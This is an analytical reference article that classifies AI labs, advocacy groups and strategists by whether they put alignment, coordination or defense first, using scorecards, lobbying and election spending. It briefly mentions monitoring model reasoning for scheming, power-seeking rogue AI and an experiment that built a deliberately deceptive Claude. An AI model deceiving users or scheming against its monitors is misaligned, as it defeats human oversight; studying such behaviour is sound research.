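# Classifying AI labs, advocacy groups and strategists by what they put first: alignment, coordination or defense

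## The three strategies and where the division comes from

People who work on the risks of advanced AI worry about AI systems escaping human control, people using AI to build weapons or break into computers, and wars between states racing for the technology. They disagree about what to put first. Some put the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend first. Others want companies or governments to agree on limits before anyone builds more capable systems. A third group expects capable AI to spread regardless of any agreement, and wants to make society harder to harm. These positions are usually called alignment, coordination and defense.

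Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Some writers use the word more broadly, for AI that acts in the best interests of humanity. Adam Jones, who has written widely on AI safety plans, prefers the narrow meaning because the broad one combines several problems. He points out that a system could serve its creators perfectly and still be bad for the rest of the world. An alignment-first strategy is to build advanced AI while treating progress on alignment as what decides success. On a typical day under this strategy, an engineer at an AI company reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, or has a second model read it, to look for signs of scheming.

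A coordination-first strategy aims at binding limits on AI development, among firms or among states, before anyone goes further. Much of the work is drafting. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out what such a limit might look like: a halt to dangerous advances in capability that leaves people free to use current, safe applications. (Superintelligence is AI far better than any human expert at nearly every mental task.)

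People with a defense-first strategy accept that capable AI will spread, and they work first on protecting against attacks and accidents. For example, a security team might use AI to find and repair holes in a hospital's software before an intruder finds them, or a biology laboratory might develop faster ways to detect a new virus.

Successful alignment might not make the other two strategies unnecessary, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* On his definition, humanity fails if AI systems that nobody intended to seek power end up dominant, and solves the problem if it builds superintelligent agents and can safely use their main abilities without that happening. People can also avoid failure by not building such agents at all, or by using them only for a few tasks under tight restrictions. But even a developer that solves the problem may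 do so too late, when a rogue system is already loose, or may have too little power compared with reckless rivals. Carlsmith also gives an argument for putting alignment first, which is that whoever solves the problem gains safe, superintelligent help with everything that remains, including coordination.

### Theories of victory

A well-behaved model, a treaty and a repaired network are all steps in some larger plan, and that plan needs a goal. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, a 2024 essay from the research organization Convergence Analysis, addresses this with a term from military strategy. A theory of victory consists of an end state in which AI no longer threatens human survival and a plan for getting there.

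The end state must reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to a negligible level and keep it there for a very long time. It must also leave humanity free to change its mind, so a safe but permanent dictatorship does not count. The plan must be plausible, which rules out persuading every major AI company to stop voluntarily and at once. It must also tell people what to do, so hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier is not enough. The theory as a whole should hold up under different assumptions about how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to control. Convergence Analysis concedes that a theory this robust would probably need a different end state and plan for each scenario.

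The demand on the end state is severe because small yearly risks accumulate. Convergence Analysis wants an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is a constant *p*, the expected time to failure is 1/*p* and the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An expected 500 years means a yearly risk of 0.2%, which adds up to about an 18% chance of catastrophe within a century. At 5,000 years, the chance is about 2%. Few people would call 18% negligible, so the criterion is strict enough only toward the upper end of the range. Convergence Analysis thinks nuclear deterrence fails the test altogether, since it protects people only as long as nuclear powers behave like rational agents.

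Separating the end state from the plan is useful because people can agree on one and disagree about the other. After 1945, both Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority over nuclear weapons. Einstein hoped to create it by agreement, while Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to impose it, fighting one or two short wars if necessary.

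### Three earlier ways of dividing the field

Convergence Analysis compared three theories of victory for AI and declined to choose between them. The first is a moratorium, in which states agree to stop development beyond some threshold and enforce the agreement by controlling computing power. It would work if it held, and humanity could lift it later, but every state would have strong reasons to cheat. The second is an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a rival. The first developer able to build such a system might set up the leviathan alone, or several might do so together. The third is defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. It means speeding up technologies that favor defenders over attackers until defense has a lasting lead. Profit-seeking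 companies have little reason to develop defensive technologies first, and it is often hard to tell in advance which side a technology will help. Convergence Analysis suspects that defensive acceleration would work better alongside a moratorium than alone.

A commenter on *AI governance needs a theory of victory* raised a harder objection to the moratorium, arguing that algorithms will keep improving until a dangerous model fits on a home computer, so a permanent ban would have to cover laptops and phones as well as data centers. According to another comment in the thread, though, controlling data centers alone might be enough for 10 or 20 years. This supports using a moratorium as a temporary halt rather than as an end state.

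Alignment is a condition of the leviathan rather than one of the three options, because a leviathan would be a disaster if the system at its center had harmful goals. Convergence Analysis proposes a rule against attempting a leviathan if the chance that the first such system has harmful goals is greater than the chance that a moratorium succeeds without a leviathan. The rule looks mistaken. If the first chance is 30% and the second is 20%, following it means giving up a leviathan with up to a 70% chance of success for a moratorium with a 20% chance. If the two failures are equally bad, the right comparison is between the chance of harmful goals and the chance that the moratorium *fails*. Under either comparison, deciding whether to attempt a leviathan requires a view on alignment.

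SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, were less concerned with end states than with what governments and campaigners should do in the coming years. (The first of the three writes under a forum name.) They found three strategies behind most of the advocacy and research they reviewed:

- Cooperative development uses national and international rules to keep trustworthy developers ahead, so that those developers can build aligned systems and deploy them to protect everyone else.
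- Strategic advantage has the United States or a group of allies take over their AI companies, formally or in effect, and win the race.
- A global moratorium slows or stops development above a certain level of capability, to buy time for alignment, governance or defense.

Anthropic and Buterin both appear under cooperative development, which is an odd pairing if the goal is to show what each actor puts first. Anthropic trains some of the most capable models in the world, while Buterin advocates decentralized protective technology in his essays. The two may well agree on what a good outcome is and still have very different priorities.

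Jones wrote the longest of the three lists for BlueDot Impact, an organization that trains people to work on AI safety. He read more than 50 plans and interviewed more than 10 researchers, and his June 2025 version has seven strategies. In two of them, "safe actors" race ahead, as an international coalition in one and as a domestic company or government project in the other. Two more rely on deterrence, with states either agreeing not to build dangerous AI and enforcing the agreement, or holding each other back with threats and sabotage. The fifth is societal resilience, which means preparing for powerful AI on the assumption that it is coming. The sixth is to muddle through with many generally useful measures, and the seventh is to combine several of the others. Jones also sorted the options from the two older schemes under his own headings, which makes all three schemes easier to compare.

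| | Convergence Analysis | SammyDMartin and colleagues | Jones for BlueDot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment-first | No separate option; a condition of the AI leviathan | No separate option; mostly inside cooperative development | Domestic safe actors race ahead (the AI companies' own plans) |
| Coordination-first | Moratorium | Global moratorium; the rules in cooperative development | Cooperative international deterrence |
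| Defense-first | Defensive acceleration | The protective technology in cooperative development | Societal resilience |
| Outside the three categories | AI leviathan, if one actor imposes it | Strategic advantage | Domestic safe actors race ahead (government-led plans); international safe actors race ahead; hostile deterrence; muddling through; combinations |

Neither of the two older schemes has a separate category for alignment. Jones comes closer, since his heading for domestic safe actors includes plans from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI to align a roughly human-level system and then use it to align stronger ones. A 2024 textbook chapter, *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, lists alignment as one class of strategy among several. The omission from the older schemes is understandable, because both are about governance and every option in them except a permanent moratorium eventually depends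 on alignment succeeding. But it makes them less useful for sorting actors, because companies that build AI and say that alignment will decide the outcome are among the most important actors.

The strategy in the bottom row of the table, strategic advantage, doesn't fit the threefold division and is the main rival to it. It means getting one country or coalition ahead and using the lead to set the terms. That is neither alignment, coordination nor defense, though its supporters may want some of each. Jones puts it under the same heading as the AI companies' alignment plans, understandably, since a company that says it must stay at the frontier to make AI safe is making much the same argument as a government that says it must stay ahead of China to do so.

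### Why the best strategy depends on the forecast

SammyDMartin and colleagues also worked out when each of their strategies is the best choice, which depends mainly on two unknowns. The first is how hard alignment is, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current methods are enough, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers. Levels 4 to 7 require techniques that are still experimental, such as probes that inspect a model's internal workings. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. The second unknown is how long it will be until AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. They count under five years as short and over twenty as long.

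With more than twenty years to go, the paper favors cooperative development however hard alignment turns out to be, because researchers and regulators have time to catch up. When time is short and alignment is easy or moderately hard, the case for strategic advantage is stronger, because somebody will probably be able to control the technology and the pressing danger is that hostile or careless people will get it too. When alignment is very hard and time is not long, the paper favors a moratorium, because it doesn't matter who develops the technology first if nobody can control it. The case for a moratorium is also stronger at the shortest timelines, even if alignment is easy, since society would have no time to prepare for misuse. In December 2024, the paper gave 2027 as an example of an extremely short timeline.

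These results depend on the generous assumptions that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them, which the paper admits is unrealistic. It judges cooperative development the easiest to enact and a moratorium the hardest, and warns that a botched moratorium that slows only the most careful developers could be worse than none. It also gives weight to reversibility, because a government can move from cooperative development to either of the other strategies, whereas a race destroys the trust that a later agreement would need. That is a decent argument for starting with cooperation when in doubt, but it weakens as the time left to switch runs out.

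If they are roughly right, an actor's strategy partly reflects a forecast. A company that thinks alignment is manageable and a campaigner who thinks it is hopeless may want the same future. Either could change strategy on new evidence without any change in values, so a label attached to an actor should include the date it was assigned.

### Why sort actors at all

One reason to classify strategies is to find those that conflict. Convergence Analysis worried that organizations might be pursuing incompatible theories of victory without knowing it. In a comment on its essay, for example, one reader who favored the leviathan wanted people to abandon defensive acceleration, arguing that many steps toward it are counterproductive for a leviathan. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues looked for such conflicts across nine visions of how the transition to powerful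 AI might go well. They found that better cybersecurity at AI developers was desirable in almost all of them, but widening the American lead over China was not, because it looks less valuable to anyone who hopes to preserve an international balance of power.

Sorting also exposes neglected work. If nearly everybody who talks about defense turns out to be funding something else, that is worth knowing.

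The third reason is that what organizations say can differ from what they do. Convergence Analysis asked actors to state their theories of victory openly, and asked other researchers to map the theories that actors hold, "explicit or implicit". An implicit theory can only be inferred from what an organization funds, builds, delays and lobbies for. Jones's last category is a combination of strategies, which he thinks may be quite a good option. Most large organizations do some of everything, so a list of activities will rarely separate them. They differ in which activity they put first when two conflict.

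Four groups matter most. Frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, do alignment research on the same systems they are racing to improve. Groups that want development halted, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI, believe nobody should build much more capable systems until the world has agreed on whether and how to do it. Defensive-acceleration writers and like-minded funders, of whom Buterin is the best known, focus on technology that protects people even if others behave badly. National-security strategists and the governments they advise see advanced AI mainly as a contest between states, and many would rather win it than call it off.

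## How to tell what an actor puts first

Most large organizations do some work on alignment, coordination and defense, so finding out which one an actor puts first takes a method. This reference uses its own because there seems to be no published method for the purpose. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, an online directory still in beta, states that no public resource shows where labs, legislators and campaigners stand on the critical questions. The method has four steps: defining what "first" means, finding the actor's stated priority, collecting evidence of its conduct, and comparing the two.

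### Step 1: what "first" means

When someone builds a house, the foundations come first, the walls and roof take the most money and effort, and none of the work can start without a permit.

People who argue about AI companies often mix these meanings up. A lab might test each model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, employ four capability researchers for every safety researcher, and promise not to train a successor until it can show that the current model is under control. Safety comes first in this lab's release schedule, but most of its researchers work on capability. If the lab keeps its promise, alignment is also a condition for training the next model.

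In this procedure, what an actor puts first is what it treats as a necessary condition. The order in which an organization does things is a poor guide, since organizations often begin with whatever is cheap or easy. Share of effort is useful evidence, but it depends heavily on what the work costs. A few dozen lawyers and diplomats can draft a treaty, whereas alignment research on the largest models takes many engineers and chips. An organization could therefore consider a treaty indispensable and still spend most of its money on something else.

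The word "condition" applies more loosely to defense. People who put defense first regard good defenses as the condition for a safe outcome, but they expect others to keep building AI whether or not those defenses are ready.

### Step 2: the stated priority

Mission statements rarely show what an actor puts first, because any actor can favor safe AI, international cooperation and strong defenses all at once. Statements about what it would do if its preferred approach were failing are more useful. For a lab, the test might be a year in which AI capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to align them. For a campaign group, it might be the collapse of treaty talks, and for a funder of defensive technology, evidence that attackers are gaining.

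A company that would hold back its own next model until alignment research caught up puts alignment first. One that thinks nobody, itself included, should go further without an agreement puts coordination first. Someone who would respond to failed talks by protecting more hospitals and power stations puts defense first. An actor that would speed up because a rival is close behind puts strategic advantage first, even if it calls its strategy a safety plan.

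The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly report card on AI companies, contains several answers of this kind. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three attached a similar condition, that well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms others could verify. None offered to stop first. These statements express a wish for coordination but don't make it a condition for continuing to build, since none of the three companies promised to stop without it.

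Positions had shifted again by the autumn, so each answer needs a date. When two documents conflict, the newer and more specific one counts for more, and a company's formal policy counts for more than an interview with its chief executive. Some actors have never answered the question, and their entry should be "not stated" even if their general reputation suggests an answer.

### Step 3: conduct and costly acts

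Conduct is what an actor does with its staff, money and computing power, what it releases or delays, and what it lobbies and campaigns for. The evidence that is easiest to find is usually also the easiest to produce. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) defines cheap talk as "the costless announcement of commitments unlikely to be honored". A company can make a promise just as easily whether or not it cares about it, so the promise isn't evidence that it does.

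A costly act is one that an actor with different priorities would not find worthwhile. Suppose a month's delay in releasing a model costs a company $100 million. A company that believes the model is unsafe values the delay at $150 million. A company without that worry gains only a reputation for caution, worth $30 million. Only the worried company delays, so observers can tell which one is worried. But if customers start to reward caution and the reputation becomes worth $120 million, both companies delay and observers can no longer tell, even though the delay still costs $100 million.

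The strongest evidence of what an actor puts first comes from acts that give up revenue or capability while rivals carry on, such as holding back a finished model or turning down a contract. How a lab uses its computing power and senior staff comes next, because both are scarce and assigning them to one job takes them away from another. Spending on lobbying and elections ranks lower, since the sums are often small for the companies involved. Rules that a company writes for itself rank lower still because it can rewrite them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached a danger threshold. Interviews, essays and signatures on open letters are the weakest evidence.

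A pledge can rank higher on this list if the actor loses something by breaking it. Mengesha proposes that companies post bonds and forfeit them if they fail to act when a trigger they declared in advance is met. A company that expected to break its pledge would then have a reason not to make it.

Even acts that involve a large sacrifice can be hard to interpret. First, the size of the sacrifice doesn't show the reason for it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That is good evidence of its limits on military work, but weak evidence of whether it puts alignment, coordination or defense first. Second, some acts aren't voluntary. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within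 days of its release. That suspension doesn't count as a delay by Anthropic, because the government made the decision.

### Step 4: the verdict and its confidence

The last step is to compare the actor's stated priority with its conduct. Confidence is high when the actor has clearly answered the question about falling behind, at least two acts of different kinds that required a sacrifice fit the answer, and no such act contradicts it. Confidence is moderate when the answer is clear but only one such act supports it, or when these acts support different answers. It is low when the actor has given no answer or when all the evidence is of a kind that required little sacrifice.

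Requiring two kinds of act is a judgment call, and someone stricter might require three. One act isn't enough because it usually has more than one possible explanation. A company might delay a model because it is worried about safety or because it is short of chips. A shortage is a much less likely explanation if the company has also moved some of its best researchers from capability to safety.

When an actor's words disagree with actions that required a sacrifice, its classification is based on the actions and the disagreement is recorded. Some actors will fit none of the three strategies, so the procedure must allow "none" as an answer, particularly for companies that seem to be pursuing strategic advantage or ordinary commercial growth more than any of the three.

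### A worked example

It is tempting to turn the comparison into a number. Take an imaginary company that has published 40 policy proposals and employs 200 people on safety. Of the proposals, 20 concern alignment, 14 coordination and 6 defense, so the stated shares are 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. Of the staff, 120 work on alignment, 20 on coordination and 60 on defense, which gives shares of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. A simple measure of the distance between the two sets is half the sum of the absolute differences:

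gap = ½ × (|0.50 − 0.60| + |0.35 − 0.10| + |0.15 − 0.30|) = ½ × (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.25

The gap is 0 when the shares match exactly and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The halving keeps each misplaced person from being counted twice, once as a surplus in one category and once as a shortage in another. With a gap of 0.25, the company would have to reassign a quarter of its safety staff to match its proposals, moving 20 people from alignment and 30 from defense to coordination.

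The same company also employs 800 people to make its models more capable. Adding them as a fourth category gives a very different result.

| | Alignment | Coordination | Defense | Capability | Gap from proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 proposals | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | |
| 200 safety staff | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | left out | 0.25 |
| All 1,000 staff | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

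The differences in the last row are 0.38, 0.33, 0.09 and 0.80, and half their sum is 0.80. Only the denominator has changed, since everyone at the company is doing the same job as before. With 200 people in the denominator, the gap measures whether the mix of safety work matches the mix of proposals, but with 1,000 it mostly measures how much of the company works on something other than safety.

The larger figure contains almost no information about the safety work. If the company split its 200 safety staff exactly as it split its proposals, into 100, 70 and 30, the gap would still be 0.80. The gap changes only if more than three-quarters of the safety staff work on defense. A critic could quote 0.80 and a press officer 0.25, and both figures would be arithmetically correct, so an honest account gives both and states the denominator for each.

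The 0.80 doesn't measure hypocrisy either. The capability share of the proposals is zero only because the example counts safety proposals and ignores product announcements. If a company says openly that it means to build the most capable models in the world, employing 800 engineers to do so is consistent with what it says.

The categories also overlap. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both better aligned and more useful to customers. Suppose 100 of the 800 capability staff do this kind of work and someone reclassifies them as alignment staff. The gap across the whole company falls from 0.80 to 0.70, while the gap within safety work rises from 0.25 to about 0.28, so the company looks more consistent by the first measure and less consistent by the second.

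Both gaps also measure share of effort, which step 1 set aside as a definition of "first". They can be a reason to look more closely at a company, but classifying it still depends on its answer about falling behind and on its actions that required a sacrifice.

### Company scorecards

Nobody has applied this procedure to the whole industry, but several studies have scored companies on related questions. The most recent large one is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the overall grade is the average of the six area scores. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

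The index is better at detecting alignment work than coordination or defense. One of its six areas, existential safety, covers each company's plan for controlling very capable systems, its monitoring of models in internal use, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. According to the summary, no company scored above a C- in this area, although the best grade in the table is a D+.

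Coordination counts for little in the grades. One indicator covers how companies engage with proposed safety laws, and another records whether they endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Both are among the ten indicators in the information-sharing area, so a company could oppose every binding limit on AI and lose at most part of one of its six area grades. On defense, there are indicators for watermarks and for rewards to people who report security holes, but none covers whether a company helps anyone outside its own user base withstand an attack.

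The reviewers graded against absolute standards, so the index measures how well a company does each thing. A rich company could earn good grades in all six areas without putting any of them first. The reviewers did compare words with deeds, and concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from commercial conduct and positions on legislation. That comparison is close to step 4, but the index doesn't measure how large the divergence is.

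The grading also warrants caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the method penalizes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Mistral has an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection matters for classification because someone who puts defense first and expects capable AI to spread anyway may care less than the panel does about controls at the original developer.

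*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for public evidence that 16 companies kept the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. It breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

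| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall (July 2026) | Future of Life Institute, existential safety (July 2026) | Wang and colleagues (evidence to December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | 83% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | C | D | 77% |
| Microsoft | not graded | not graded | 73% |
| Meta | D+ | F | 67% |
| xAI | F | F | not a signatory |

Companies in this study scored points for publishing evidence that they had done something. The commitments mostly did not require them to publish, so a company that did the work without publishing evidence scored zero. Other points were too easy to get. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. OpenAI scored high but did not show that it empowers its trust and safety teams, an indicator that only Google and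 Inflection satisfied.

Two scorers working independently agreed on 363 of the 480 yes-or-no judgments, or 76%, and the researchers wrote more specific criteria as disagreements came up. The procedure above is looser, so two people applying it should expect to disagree at least as often.

The study by Wang and colleagues distinguishes poorly among the three strategies. Only one of its 30 indicators covers advancing AI safety research, so alignment barely affects the total. Four indicators cover sharing information, which coordination would require, but every company earned the point for joining a forum by belonging to the same government-run consortium. None of the 30 concerns a limit on development. A single indicator combines work against cyber threats with work on climate change and cancer detection.

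The companies scored worst on protecting their models' trained parameters from theft. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds, which caps the average at about 21%. Even a perfect score would not show which strategy a company puts first, because Delaney and colleagues found better security at AI developers desirable under almost every vision they examined.

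A frontier safety policy is a lab's published account of which safeguards must be in place at which level of capability. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on prevention, through tests, release conditions and limits on use, and neglect what labs, governments and infrastructure operators would do together if prevention failed. The explanation is that each company has an economic reason to leave such preparation to the others. Everyone would benefit from a prepared society, but the burden would fall on whoever slowed down or paid for standby capacity.

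Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modeled on climate change, people who don't know where a catastrophic threshold lies stop contributing to the common effort, even when they would prefer to cooperate. To address this, Mengesha proposes a public registry where labs and other organizations would file plans for specified emergencies, including what would trigger action and what resources they would commit.

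The paper is one person's conceptual argument, with no scores or dataset, so it can't be used to rank companies, but it helps explain why defense is hard to find in lab documents. What Mengesha calls coordination is mostly joint preparation for accidents and attacks, which counts as defense-first in this report. An actor could support all of it without wanting any limit on development. Mengesha also reads the labs' policies generously, as firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment if safeguards are missing, citing Anthropic's 2023 policy and OpenAI's April 2025 policy. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found both companies retreating from pledges to pause.

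### Published research and computing power

Counting papers seems like a more direct way to see what companies work on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had produced between January 2022 and July 2024. It left out unpublished research and anything shared in a form other than a paper. It also noted that companies may withhold results that would help competitors. A count like this can detect alignment research, but it will understate how much is done at companies that publish less of their work.

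*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 969 generative AI papers on all topics from Google DeepMind, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. Google DeepMind could therefore publish the most safety papers of the three while giving safety the smallest share of its research. There was also some evidence that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. A drop in a company's safety papers may therefore mean only that it has become more secretive about all its research.

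The largest count, *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers the whole field, using 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. It measured the share of safety research by year and conference, and looked at its subfields and methods. Shares by conference don't show what any single lab puts first, and the names of subfields can mislead. In machine learning, "defense" usually means protecting a model from people who try to trick it, not protecting a hospital from people who use a model to attack it. A rise in papers on defense would therefore not show a turn toward defense-first. Counts of technical papers also miss almost all work on coordination, because people rarely submit proposals such as draft treaties to machine-learning conferences.

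How a lab divides its computing power would be better evidence of its priorities than its papers, because a chip running a safety experiment is unavailable for training or for customers. Very little of this information is public. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure combines safety research with capability research and other internal uses. Gan's model of a lab assumes that safety gets 5% of computing power, which is not a measurement.

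The best-known pledge of this kind has the same denominator problem. In 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. The words "to date" fix the amount, so if OpenAI's total computing power then grew tenfold, it could keep its promise with 2% of the new total.

Outsiders rarely ask where a lab gets extra computing power for safety, but in Gan's model the source also affects when its next models arrive. In the baseline, capability research gets 50% of the total, customers get 45% and safety gets 5%. If a lab moves five percentage points from customers to safety, its next models arrive on schedule. If another lab takes them from capability research, that research slows by about 5%, because the model assumes that its pace follows the square root of the computing power it receives. Both labs would report a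 safety share of 10%, but the second has accepted a delay in its models, which is stronger evidence that it puts alignment first. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need figures for all three uses before and after the change. Even then, Gan notes, safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research.

### Lobbying

American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). It was a record quarter for each. The three figures add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting. Nvidia used a definition from the tax code and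 the two labs used the one in the lobbying law, so Nvidia's figure can't be compared exactly with theirs.

Anthropic and OpenAI can at least be compared on lobbying spending. *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (Fakti.bg, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of the year and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Over nine months, the totals were about $5.6 million for Anthropic and $3.8 million for OpenAI. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (UA.News, 2026), though it has many more subjects to lobby on.

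These are cheap acts by the standard of step 3. Nvidia's record quarter of lobbying cost less than a millionth of its market value, which Infobae put at around $6 trillion. The totals also don't show what the money was for. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thought the industry's lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

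The topics listed in lobbying filings are more informative than the amounts spent. OpenAI's third-quarter filing covers cybersecurity assessments of its most advanced models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. The antitrust item matters to coordination because competitors that agreed to slow down together might otherwise break competition law. Anthropic's filing includes export controls in a bill called the AI Overwatch Act. But controls on chip exports can appeal both to a national-security strategist who wants to stay ahead of China and to a campaigner who wants to restrict computing power everywhere. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also notes that listing a bill doesn't show whether the company supported it. The filings can point to an interest in coordination or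 strategic advantage, but only a company's public position shows which side it took. They could also reveal support for public spending on defense. They show almost nothing about alignment, since a lab doesn't need a vote in Congress to study its own models.

### Election spending

Far more money went into the 2026 midterm elections, where two networks of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) took opposite sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted a light federal framework in place of state laws, while Public First supported candidates who favor stricter rules. Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

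Who gave the money matters for classification. Anthropic gave as a company, and by September it had provided half of the $80 million collected by Public First's fundraising arm, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic's contribution was about seven times what it spent on lobbying in the first nine months of the year. The best-known donors to Leading the Future were individuals: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm holds a large stake in OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that the companies stress their independence from the political groups. It also reports that OpenAI's global policy chief was involved in conceiving Leading the Future, and that millions of dollars on the other side came from donors whose names are not public.

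An officer's political donations are better evidence of the officer's priorities than of the company's. Brockman, an OpenAI officer, and his wife gave $50 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*. In September he backed out of giving a further $25 million to Leading the Future's network, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Neither decision binds OpenAI. NDTV Profit puts the election spending of Elon Musk, who runs xAI, above $445 million, and about half of that went to supporting Republicans in Texas. Spending that much on a whole party is almost no evidence of his priorities for AI safety.

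*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta set up its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state-level AI rules. The committee's existence and purpose are better evidence of what Meta puts first than any spending figure.

Election results are a poor measure of what donors wanted. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The two networks together put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). In their clearest fight, a New York primary in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, and Public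 First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Bores mattered to both sides mainly because of AI regulation, so their spending on this race is better evidence of their aims than the money that went to safe incumbents.

Election spending can therefore separate supporters of AI regulation from opponents. Anthropic's gifts seem to go fairly strongly against its own interests, because a company doesn't usually pay to elect people who want to restrict it, although critics can argue that strict rules would hurt its rivals more. At most, the gifts are evidence that Anthropic wants binding rules of some kind. A candidate who favors safety testing and public disclosure may not want to stop anyone from building a more capable model, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. A coordination-first donor would back limits that must be in place before development goes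 further, and neither network campaigned for that. The spending also doesn't show whether a donor puts alignment or defense first.

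## Anthropic: building carefully while asking for limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a leading AI developer, and since September 2026 its chief executive has been asking for AI development to slow down. Its founders left OpenAI to start a company that put safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that they believed leading on safety meant building advanced models as well as writing papers about them. An Anthropic researcher was then working on a version of Claude that deceives its users, to find out whether standard training methods would remove the deception, and this experiment needed a model capable enough to deceive people.

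### The Race to the Top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls its strategy a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says it is supposed to work in three ways. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, and other companies adopt them. Its good practices attract talented staff, so competitors copy the practices. Its risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry. If this works, AI is less dangerous overall than it would be without Anthropic, even though Anthropic is one more company building it. Amodei distinguishes this strategy from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

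His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, but he gives no figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on Substack as thezvi, suggests that people who want a job at Anthropic may cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

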